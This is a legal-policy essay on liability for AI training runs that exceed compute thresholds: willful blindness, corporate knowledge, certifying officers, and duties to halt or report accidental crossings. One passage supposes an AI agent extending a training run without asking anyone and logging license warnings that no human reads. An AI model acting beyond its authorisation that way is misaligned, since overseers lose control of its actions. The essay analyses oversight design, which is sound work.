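A developer's own count is the best evidence that it knew its training compute, so a crime that requires knowledge of the amount gives developers a reason not to count. At the developer that didn't measure, the head of training thought the run would very likely pass 10^26 operations and made sure that nobody found out whether it did. If knowledge meant certainty, his efforts to avoid finding out would give him a defense. The doctrine of willful blindness mostly removes this defense, but it probably doesn't cover a developer that simply never checks.

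### A driver and a deep fryer

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space but did not investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he hadn't known it was there. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him anyway if his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

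In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not completely certain of. He also thought that many drug couriers could truthfully deny positive knowledge of what they carried. If the law required such knowledge, a jury that followed the law would have to acquit them.

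The U.S. Supreme Court defined the doctrine in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer from a sample it bought in Hong Kong, knowing that products made for overseas markets usually carry no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The justices held, eight to one, that a jury could treat Pentalpha as knowing about the patent. Under their test, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

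The justices rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" because that test required neither a high probability nor any effort to stay ignorant. This was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

The unmeasuring developer meets both requirements, because its head of training expected a crossing and took several steps to avoid confirming it.

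### Two other definitions of knowledge

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he deliberately avoided learning it. But the Code's drafters explained that the rule covers existing facts and not the future results of a defendant's own conduct. A defendant knows his conduct will cause a result only if he is practically certain that it will.

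Until a training run crosses the compute threshold, the crossing is only a forecast, and a developer that thinks it 80 percent likely does not yet "know" of it under the Code. Afterward the crossing is an existing fact, and the same 80 percent might be enough. The unmeasuring developer performed the last third of its operations above the threshold, so prosecutors could base their case on that part of the run. If the run had ended at 1.01×10^26 operations, that part would have been much smaller.

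U.S. export regulations avoid this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids facts. The definition helps determine when an exporter needs a license, but the main export crime separately requires willfulness.

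In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau applied this definition to AI training. Suppliers of advanced chips may need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve weapons programs or military intelligence. The bureau added that suppliers may not "self-blind" to avoid the requirement.

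| Definition | Must the defendant have tried not to find out? | Does a high probability suffice for future facts? |
|---|---|---|
| *Global-Tech* | Yes | Not addressed |
| Model Penal Code | No | No, if they result from the defendant's conduct |
| Export regulations | No, though avoidance is evidence of awareness | Yes |

The export wording suits training runs best, with one change. The regulations provide that awareness "is inferred" from avoidance. A criminal statute should instead provide that it "can be inferred", as another Commerce Department rule does (eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*), so that the jury is free to reject the inference.

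### Five ways of not knowing

Telling staff not to calculate a total is the clearest case of avoidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance* warns exporters against telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use a product. It adds that a policy of avoiding bad information would usually count against a company in an enforcement case. An order not to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time is similar if the person who gave it expected the total to exceed 10^26 operations. A manager who bans informal estimates because a proper one is coming is not avoiding the total.

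*Switching off usage logs* also satisfies the test if the purpose was to avoid seeing the total, but engineers may have ordinary reasons, such as the cost of storage. A departure from the developer's usual practice would help a jury decide between these explanations. Justia's *United States v. Chogsom* (2019) describes an appeal by Tantchev, a businessman who scrutinized certain shipping containers less than he did the rest of his business. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the jury could count this against him. A jury could likewise count it against a developer if it logged every small experiment but not its largest run.

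*Splitting records between vendors* is harder to classify. Using several vendors because no single one has enough chips is innocent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares dividing a run among cloud providers to splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports, and finds that dividing a run is difficult to detect if the providers don't share information. A split mainly hides the total from other people. The developer that planned it usually knows the total, in which case prosecutors don't need willful blindness. The doctrine would matter if managers also forbade anyone to combine the invoices, or showed their lawyer only one vendor's bills when asking whether they needed a license. The second tactic closely resembles Pentalpha's.

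A *stale estimate* protects a developer only if someone still believes it. Suppose engineers estimate 8×10^25 operations, and the company then adds 50 percent more training data, which raises the total to 1.2×10^26. A manager who knows about both the estimate and the extra data but turns down an offer to update the figure is probably willfully blind, while one who never heard about the extra data is not. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance* rules out knowledge if the defendant actually believed the contrary or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

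*Never asking* probably falls outside the doctrine. If nobody at the company suspected that the total was near the threshold, nobody believed there was a high probability of crossing it. If somebody did suspect it, prosecutors would still have to show a deliberate step to avoid the answer, and doing nothing usually isn't one. Browning noted that the instruction given to Jewell's jury did not allow a conviction based only on suspicion and a failure to inquire fully.

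Later courts have enforced this limit. Roberto Macias, a bus operator, moved drug money to Mexico and said he thought it came from smuggling migrants. He received 25 years for drug conspiracy. The Seventh Circuit reversed his conviction in an opinion by Judge Posner because there was too little evidence that he had avoided learning the truth. The same court ordered a new trial for L.E. Myers, a company convicted of a workplace safety crime. The court found "deliberate indifference to the facts" but no deliberate avoidance, according to Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Week in Review* (2009).

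The closest precedent concerns a failure to measure. ELR's *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc* (1985) summarizes a prosecution for disposing of equipment that contained illegal concentrations of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. To convict, the government had to prove that the defendants knew the concentration was over the legal limit. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge should not have instructed the jury on willful blindness, because there was too little evidence that the defendants had avoided finding out.

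A nonbinding 2016 Ninth Circuit decision offers some authority the other way. It upheld a deliberate-ignorance jury instruction in the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload cargo on a deserted beach at midnight, because failing to inquire in those circumstances could be deliberate ignorance. A developer that booked enough chips for three times the threshold and never asked about the total might face a similar ruling, but a large chip order is much easier to explain than a midnight delivery.

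### What a prosecutor could use as evidence

Cloud bills would often show roughly how large a run was. If the developer that didn't measure used chips with a maximum speed of 2×10^15 operations a second, and they averaged half that speed, the bill would show about 42 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, those would cost $83 million. For the run to stay under 10^26 operations, the chips would have had to average less than a third of their maximum speed. Prosecutors could compare that figure with the speeds the company had achieved in earlier runs.

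Unlike a bill, the records of a job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, may show whether the chips were used for training. Budget approvals help show what individual managers believed. An executive who signs for $83 million will normally have seen a plan. If the plan gives the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone who knows the standard formula can quickly calculate the total training compute.

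Avoidance is harder to prove, because the best evidence is usually a message or a witness. Midpage's *United States v. Charles Yi* (2013) describes a chief executive whose company had reports indicating asbestos in the ceilings of a condominium complex. He had staff get bids for removing it, then refused to pay, and workers scraped the ceilings without adequate protection. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Yi* (2013) reports the same two-part test in that case. A developer that asked its lawyers how long a license would take, then told them to drop the subject, would leave similar evidence.

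Deleting logs helps a developer less if it rents its chips. As *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains, a cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's hardware or the system software that runs it, so the provider may still have usable records. A company that owns its data center can delete nearly everything, but federal law punishes destroying records to obstruct a federal matter with up to 20 years in prison.

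### Whether the doctrine stretches knowledge too far

Anthony Kennedy dissented in both leading cases, as a Ninth Circuit judge in *Jewell* and as a Supreme Court justice in *Global-Tech* 35 years later. He mainly objected that judges may not replace the mental state Congress chose with another they consider equally bad. In the later dissent, he cited several scholars who had criticized the doctrine, including Douglas Husak, Craig Callender, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan.

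Kennedy's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court also questioned whether avoiding knowledge is as bad as having it. He wondered whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and suggested that the answer might depend on the lawyer's reasons. At an AI company, one manager might refuse a count in order to deny knowledge later, and another because a written total could leak to a competitor. The Ninth Circuit doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the defendant avoided knowledge in order to have a defense, so both managers could be guilty.

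Kennedy's other worry was that juries would convict people for carelessness. Jewell's jury was never expressly told that he had to be aware of a high probability, or that an honest belief in his innocence would clear him. Kennedy gave the example of a child who carries home a gift-wrapped package from his mother and deliberately doesn't look inside. The current Ninth Circuit instruction includes both points. But the reversals in *Macias*, *L.E. Myers* and *Pacific Hide* show that trial judges have let juries consider the doctrine on thin evidence, and a defendant may already be in prison before winning an appeal. The Supreme Court also upheld the verdict in *Global-Tech* even though that jury hadn't heard the two-part test either.

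Defenders answer that without the doctrine, contrived ignorance would be a complete defense. Kennedy replied that a jury can often infer actual knowledge from the avoidance, since knowledge doesn't require certainty. He is probably right about the developer that didn't measure, whose head of training had little real doubt. His approach works less well for a manager who thought there was a 70 percent chance of crossing the threshold. A legislature writing a new offense can settle the question of judicial power by defining knowledge in the statute, but it would still have to make the moral judgment.

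### What the statute could add

A *separate duty to measure* is the only main remedy that would reach a developer that never checked how much computation it used. The law could require a running count of operations and a preserved record for any project whose chips could perform 5×10^25 operations at maximum speed in the time booked. A university laboratory with 1,000 chips rated at 2×10^15 operations a second could perform only about 5×10^24 in 30 days, so the duty would not apply to it. A small company above the threshold would have to keep the count and store the record, which would cost little compared with renting the chips.

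If failing to count brought a modest fine and knowingly crossing the threshold brought three years in prison, a developer planning to cross it would skip the count and pay the fine. An honest lapse should therefore lead to a small civil penalty, but a deliberate refusal to count should carry the same maximum sentence as knowingly training without a license.

Under a *presumption of knowledge* based on hardware capacity, the law would presume that a developer knew it had passed 10^26 if the chips it booked could have done so. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable inference about smuggled heroin in *Turner v. United States* (1970), reasoning that dealers learn where it comes from unless they practice "a studied ignorance to which they are not entitled". But capacity is much weaker evidence of knowledge. The presumption would treat the developer that honestly miscalculated as if it had known,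 and a small firm that rented chips only to run finished models might have to pay lawyers to explain itself. It would be fairer to instruct jurors that they *may* consider capacity, which they can already do.

Requiring only recklessness about the amount would remove the need to prove that a developer deliberately avoided learning it, and would add no paperwork. But a small developer near the threshold, unsure what risk a jury would accept, may have to pay for advice or train a smaller model than the law allows.

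Legislators could also widen the definition of knowledge, as export officials once tried to do. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed treating an exporter as knowing something if a reasonable person in its position would conclude it was more likely than not. The new definition would not apply to the bureau's description of criminal liability. The bureau also proposed protecting exporters that reported how they had resolved warning signs, and expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It predicted minimal costs for small firms, partly because it thought companies already treated "more likely than not" as a high probability.

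Industry was not persuaded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) received 18 comments, and the most common objection was that the bureau had changed the standard while claiming to clarify it. Some commenters thought applying for a license would be simpler than using the safe harbor. The bureau withdrew the proposal. A legislature that wants to punish negligence should explicitly create a negligence offense.

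The model offense would work best with a measurement duty for large projects and a recklessness standard for the amount of compute. The duty gives an honest developer a clear task and produces the records a court would need. The recklessness standard covers a developer that sees the count approaching 10^26 and lets the run continue.

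## Whose knowledge counts when a company trains a model

A running count records how many operations a company has used, but the person who reads it may not know what the company's license allows. In a large laboratory, researchers choose the size of the model and the amount of data, so they can calculate the total number of operations. Infrastructure staff see how many chips run and for how long, and the finance department sees the bill. The lawyers know the terms of the license but may never look at a training plan. If the crime requires knowledge, a court has to decide whether the company knows a fact when each employee knows only part of it.

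A hypothetical laboratory has a license for a training run of up to 2×10^26 operations, and the law treats any operations beyond that limit as unlicensed. The laboratory plans a run of 1.8×10^26 operations on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, which would take 104 days. Six weeks in, the head of training adds a third more data, which raises the total to 2.4×10^26 operations and the length to 139 days. She assumes that the license covers the project whatever its size. The infrastructure manager extends the booking, and the finance department approves an increase from $100 million to $133 million. The lawyer who obtained the license knows the limit but last heard a figure of 1.8×10^26. The run passes the limit on day 116 because nobody has had the two-minute conversation that would have revealed the problem.

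### The American rule and the bank's tellers

In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this form of liability in 1909, in a case about a railroad's illegal rebates. The employee can be junior, and the company is usually liable even if managers had forbidden the conduct. The developer that didn't measure its compute would therefore be guilty through its head of training. The laboratory with the outgrown license would not be guilty of a knowing offense under this rule, because no employee knew both numbers.

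Prosecutors can try to fill that gap with collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees separately know. The leading authority is Judge Bownes's opinion for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 large withdrawals from one branch. Each time, he handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The $10,000 reporting rule behind *Ratzlaf* covered these withdrawals, but the bank reported none of them until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

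The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. But the offense also required willfulness, which pooled knowledge alone could not prove. Prosecutors had to prove either that an employee had willfully failed to file a required report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

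The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts. The bank argued on appeal that the collective knowledge instruction let jurors convict it for having a poor communications network. Bownes answered that the instruction was necessary because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

It is hard to tell from the evidence how much the pooling mattered. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The bank had also instructed branch managers and head tellers, in an internal memo, to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury could have found that individual employees knew everything necessary, although it acquitted the two people who seemed most likely to have known.

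### Why later judges resisted

Judge Tatel's opinion in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) rejected collective knowledge in a civil fraud case that closely resembles the laboratory's situation. The company, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while it was also working for businesses involved in that kind of recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine all employees' knowledge "into one collective pool of information", and they found that the company had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment.

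The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. Tatel pointed out that the jury could have found knowing fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew of both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. He quoted another court's warning about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". The jury had awarded $78 for breach of contract, but the finding of knowing fraud brought the judgment to about $6.5 million.

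The opinion distinguished the bank case first by saying that the bank's guilt depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That reading is generous, since the jury could also convict the bank for organizational indifference. The second and better distinction is that the False Claims Act, the fraud statute the opinion was applying, defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A company that arranges its departments so that nobody learns the truth may therefore already be liable. Pooling employees' knowledge would mainly extend liability to companies whose employees had honestly failed to talk to each other.

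That reasoning has less force against a crime that requires actual knowledge, because the gap that worried Bownes would remain. The four-tier schedule partly closes it by accepting recklessness about the amount of compute. But the head of training knew the amount and was wrong about the license, and the schedule's knowing tier requires actual knowledge that no license covers the run. Drafters should accept recklessness on that element too. Prosecutors could then convict a laboratory whose managers saw a serious risk that the license did not cover a larger run and carried on without checking. They would not need to combine what innocent people knew.

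### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English law long had a much narrower rule. In September 1969, a Tesco store in Northwich advertised a shilling off a packet of washing powder but was selling it at full price. Tesco had a defense if it had taken all due care and another person was at fault, and it blamed the store's manager, who had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords agreed in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (decided in 1971, reported in 1972), holding that the manager was "another person" because he was not part of the company's directing mind.

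Charles Fletcher-Cooke, an MP, complained in a parliamentary debate that a large firm could now escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971).

Large companies were the hardest to prosecute under the rule. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a 2018 ruling in a case against Barclays required the person at fault to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant function. A head of training who needed the board's approval for a large run would probably not have met that requirement.

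Parliament replaced the rule in two steps. From December 26, 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this liability to every criminal offense from June 29, 2026, as Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run, or in actually running, the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities. A person's job title doesn't determine whether they qualify, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). At an AI company, the head of training would very likely be a senior manager.

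Good compliance procedures are no defense under section 250, and the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) contrasts this with American law and gives the example of a company that could be guilty of fraud against itself because a manager stole from it. Red Lion Chambers' *Red Lion Fraud Breakfast Summary Note* (2026) records that one speaker at a July 2026 event worried that the test now applied to thousands of offenses, while another defended it for focusing on the people with real control. As of May 2026, prosecutors had not brought a case under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how courts will read the definition.

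Section 250 still makes the company liable only if a single manager committed the offense. The head of training did not know the license's limit, so she did not commit a knowing offense that the law could attribute to the company.

### Australia and Canada

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company has the required knowledge if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove that the company's culture, including its policies and ordinary practices, encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. If researchers routinely changed their plans without telling the lawyers, and managers accepted this, prosecutors would have a plausible case. A single lapse at a company that normally checked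 such changes would be much weaker evidence. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so it is uncertain how much they would have to prove.

Canada changed its rules in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners. For a crime that requires knowledge, a senior officer must have taken part in the crime, had the required state of mind while directing others to commit it, or known about it and failed to take all reasonable steps to stop it. The officer must also have intended at least partly to benefit the organization. For a crime of negligence, prosecutors can combine the conduct of several employees, but must also show that the responsible senior officer fell markedly below a reasonable standard of care.

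| Rule | Is the laboratory guilty of knowing unlicensed training? |
|---|---|
| US, one employee's knowledge | No |
| US, *Bank of New England* | Yes, by adding the researcher's total to the lawyer's limit |
| US, *Science Applications* | No, unless the statute also covers recklessness and managers were reckless |
| UK, *Tesco* | No |
| UK, section 250 | No, because no senior manager knew both numbers |
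| Australia | Only if the company's culture led to the violation or failed to require compliance |
| Canada | No, though a negligence charge might succeed |

Combining employees' conduct makes more sense for negligence than for knowledge. A company that fails to connect its researchers with its lawyers has been careless, so a negligence conviction is accurate. Convicting it of knowingly training without a license would mean attributing to the company an awareness that no person there had.

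Now suppose the infrastructure manager had mentioned the new total to the lawyer, who did nothing. One employee would then have known both numbers, and an American court could attribute that knowledge to the company. The result in Britain is less clear, because the head of training, who trained the model, didn't know what the lawyer knew. A licensing law should state that a company knows whatever any employee responsible for its training or its licenses learns in that job.

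### A warning that only software has read

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now help monitor training runs. At OpenAI, they increasingly troubleshoot and monitor research runs, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each human day. People there still decide whether to scale up or pause a system, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. Prosecutors would therefore usually have a human decision to examine.

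If an AI agent extended a training run without asking anyone, the company would still have trained the model. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It is harder to decide whether the company knew about the violation. For example, an AI agent might log a warning on day 116 that the run has passed its licensed limit, and no human might read it during the remaining 23 days.

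Under existing rules, the warning probably does not count as the company's knowledge. Even the instruction in *Bank of New England* let jurors add up only what employees knew, and software is not an employee. Singapore's highest court faced a related question in 2020, in a civil dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known. That approach suited programs that followed fixed rules, but the person who set up a monitoring agent may not know what it will find months later.

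The argument for counting a software warning as the company's knowledge is that a company could otherwise avoid knowledge indefinitely by leaving all the reading to software. But a large run can produce a great many alerts, and treating each one as knowledge would make the company liable for knowing things that nobody had noticed. It would also give companies a reason to switch alerts off.

If nobody at the company read a license warning, a court should ask why. If managers sent such warnings to a folder they knew nobody opened, that is evidence of recklessness or deliberate avoidance. If the warning was lost among thousands of routine messages, the company was probably negligent. But if an engineer opened and understood the warning, the company knew from that moment.

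A license condition could prevent most of these disputes by requiring that any warning about the licensed limit go to a named person, and that the run stop automatically if nobody acknowledges the warning within 24 hours. The laboratory's run performs about 1.7×10^24 operations a day, so a 24-hour delay would add less than 1 percent of its limit. The company should not rely on an agent alone to count the operations. The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by agents at OpenAI had needed human intervention.

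### An officer who signs for the total

A legislature could also require each licensed developer to name an officer who certifies its compute. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports, and an officer who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

A signature identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't prove what that person knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. SAIC had also certified repeatedly that it had no conflicts, and the case against it still depended on which employees knew what.

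The certificate should therefore require the officer to get the planned total from the researchers, the chip-hours from the infrastructure staff and the limit from the lawyers before a run starts, and to sign a statement listing all three. The company would need a new certificate before any change that raised the total. At the laboratory, one person would then have seen both the total and the limit about six weeks into the run, more than two months before it passed the limit.

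The main objection is that the officer would become a scapegoat. A board could appoint somebody with an impressive title and no power, press that person to sign, and blame them afterward, much as Tesco blamed its store manager. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving the officer authority to stop a run and direct access to the board. The licensing authority could also approve each appointment. British financial regulators do this for some senior managers, but Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a proposal to let firms notify the regulator of some appointments instead of seeking approval, which lawyers warned could let unsuitable people in. An AI authority would have only a few frontier developers to supervise, so it could require approval for every appointment.

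The officer should be guilty only for signing a statement they knew was false or for skipping the required checks, not for an error the checks failed to reveal. An employee who deliberately gave the officer a false figure should be guilty instead, and the company should be liable on the basis of what that employee knew. Senior executives should also remain open to prosecution. Many British statutes punish directors and managers who consent to a company's offense, connive in it or cause it by neglect, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine could serve a similar purpose in the United States.

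Certification would not reach the trading firm, which never contacted the authority and so would have no certifying officer.

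## What the law should require when a run crosses the threshold by accident

An officer can certify a careful forecast that turns out to be wrong. A crossing is accidental when a run exceeds the threshold although the developer planned and expected to stay below it. The law has to specify what the developer must do next, because the number of operations keeps rising until someone stops the run.

### How crossings happen

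One way to cross the threshold by accident is to extend a run. In the earlier worked example, the chips ran faster than expected and used up the planned data after 117 days of a 132-day booking. Suppose a manager sees that the chips are paid for for another two weeks and has the team add data until the booking ends. She assumes the old estimate still holds because the number of chips and the number of days haven't changed. The run crosses 10^26 after 130 days.

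If a developer plans to train for a fixed time, higher utilization also increases total compute without any extension, which is how the miscalculating developer went over the threshold. Post-training can also add more compute than the developer budgeted for, especially if the first results of reinforcement learning are disappointing.

A developer can discover months after a run ended, when it corrects its calculation, that the run crossed the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They found it unclear whether the 2023 U.S. executive order on AI counted the compute used before the expansion. A developer that used 3×10^25 operations on the small model and 8×10^25 on the enlarged one might report only the second figure, then learn that its total was 1.1×10^26.

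Finally, officials might lower the threshold during a run. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure as technology changes. The U.S. Constitution forbids punishing a developer for operations it performed before a lower limit took effect, but would not protect a developer that continued the run afterward. Because this kind of crossing is foreseeable, a notice period or a temporary license can deal with it.

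### Innocent at the crossing, knowing an hour later

If the offense requires knowledge of the amount of compute used, a developer that crosses the threshold unawares is innocent at that moment. But if an engineer checks the total an hour later and the run continues, someone is then knowingly adding to it.

English judges considered this sequence in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). Vincent Fagan drove his car onto a police officer's foot, possibly by accident. When the officer told him, he switched off the engine and left the car there for a while. Fagan argued that he had done nothing after forming a guilty intention. The court upheld his conviction for assault by two votes to one, treating the driving and the waiting as one continuing act. That reasoning applies even better to a training run, because the developer is still actively training the model.

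American courts are more reluctant to treat a crime as continuing. Robert Toussie failed to register for the draft when he turned 18 in 1959, and prosecutors did not charge him until 1967. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that his crime was complete in 1959, so the five-year time limit had expired. The Court would treat an offense as continuing only if the statute's wording clearly required it or the nature of the crime left little doubt. A defense lawyer could argue that the model offense is likewise complete when the total passes 10^26, so what the developer learned later is irrelevant. The statute should prevent that argument by making it a crime to perform further training operations after learning that the total is over the threshold.

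Because the miscalculating developer knew that large runs need a license, continuing the run after discovering the excess would have put it in the willful tier of the four-tier schedule, which has a ten-year maximum. Without that discovery, it faced only a doubtful negligence case with a one-year maximum.

The developer discovered the excess a week after training ended, when it was too late to stop the run. The nearest comparison is *R v Miller* (1983), in which a squatter woke to find that his cigarette had set the mattress smoldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had ignored a danger he had created. Deriving a duty to report excess compute from that case would be a stretch, so the legislature would have to write one.

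### Halt, continue or give early warning

A legislature could require the developer to halt the run at once, or let the developer report the crossing and continue until officials decide whether the run may go on. It could also require the developer to report before the crossing, when a forecast passes a set level.

Letting a developer report the crossing and keep training is the most convenient rule for the developer, but it protects the public least. The run in the worked example performs about 7.7×10^23 operations a day. If officials took 90 days to review an application, a developer that kept training would add 6.9×10^25 operations, bringing its total to about 1.7×10^26 before it got an answer. Any developer could then get three months of unlicensed training by crossing the threshold deliberately and reporting it as an accident.

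OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also weakens the case for this rule. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It was not discussing compute thresholds, but a developer that has just crossed one by mistake is unlikely to have such documentation ready for a model of that size.

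The halt rule has a precedent in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have required developers of medium-concern systems to register their maximum compute in advance and test their models every month. If a model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, it would have counted as high-concern, and its developer would have had to report it and stop training. Applicants for training permits would also have had to explain how they would respond to departures from their predictions, including by halting completely.

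Early warning disrupts a run least, because the run is still lawful and can continue while officials read the notice. An unlicensed developer should have to notify officials when it forecasts that a run will exceed 9.5×10^25. In the worked example, the manager's proposal to add data would have triggered this duty 13 days before the run crossed the threshold. But early warning can't replace a duty to halt, because some developers will not update their forecasts. The law should require both and let officials give interim permission to continue.

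### Europe's two-week clock

The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission, but not to halt the run. *Article 52* sets the deadline as "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 training operations), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

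The clock can therefore start in two ways, and the first doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. Suppose a licensing law copied that wording for the 10^26 threshold. The miscalculating developer crossed on day 106, finished training on day 116 and found the excess a week later. That was more than two weeks after the crossing, so the developer would have missed the deadline before it knew the deadline applied.

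That may be tolerable when the penalty is an administrative fine, for which the Commission must show at least negligence. It would be a bad basis for a crime of failing to report, where the reporting period should start when the developer learns of the crossing. Two weeks is also too long for a developer that is still training, since the run in the worked example would add more than a tenth of the threshold in that time.

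### What pollution law does about accidents

The U.S. Superfund law of 1980 (formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA) is a good model for when the duty to report should begin. A person in charge of a ship or facility must notify the federal National Response Center as soon as they learn that it has released more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance. Releases that a federal permit allows are exempt, as licensed training would be. Failing to notify is a separate crime with a maximum of three years in prison for a first offense, so a person who was not at fault for a leak can still be convicted of failing to report it.

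A duty to report can fall on junior people. David Carr, a maintenance foreman at an Army base, had workers dump old cans of paint in a pit and did not report it. In *United States v. Carr* (1989), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction because even a low-ranking supervisor may be able to detect and stop a release. At an AI company, the duty to halt a run should likewise reach whoever can stop it when it passes 10^26 operations, but the company should be responsible for notifying the authority in writing.

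In return for the report, CERCLA bars prosecutors from using it, or information obtained by exploiting it, against the person who made it in any criminal case except one for perjury or false statements. The restriction does not stop civil claims, and prosecutors can still use evidence they found independently.

Joseph Hazelwood, the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, tested a similar clause in the federal law on oil spills. He had radioed the Coast Guard about 20 minutes after his tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, but a state appeals court threw out the conviction because the evidence came from his report. In 1993 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could use evidence that officials would inevitably have discovered without the report, and after further appeals the conviction stood.

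Prosecutors successfully argued against Hazelwood that officials would have noticed a tanker leaking millions of gallons of oil even without his report. They could seldom make that argument about a training run that went 1 percent over a limit, because officials might never notice it. If an AI law barred prosecutors from using a report or any evidence it led to, a chief executive who had deliberately broken the law could make the case against him almost impossible to prove by reporting it. Congress narrowed the oil-spill clause in 1990 so that it protects only individuals, and only against use of the report itself. An AI law should copy that version, which leaves open whether the company deserves leniency for reporting.

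### What it costs to stop

Hardware fails often, so large training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the other data engineers need to resume. Engineers can save one just before a planned pause and lose almost no work. The larger cost is idle chips. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $960,000 a day, so leaving them idle through a 90-day review would cost $86 million, about two-thirds of the price of the whole 132-day booking. Most developers would put the chips to other work, so they would usually lose less. A startup that had rented them for this one run might have no other work for them, and might have to wait for new chips if its booking ended during the review.

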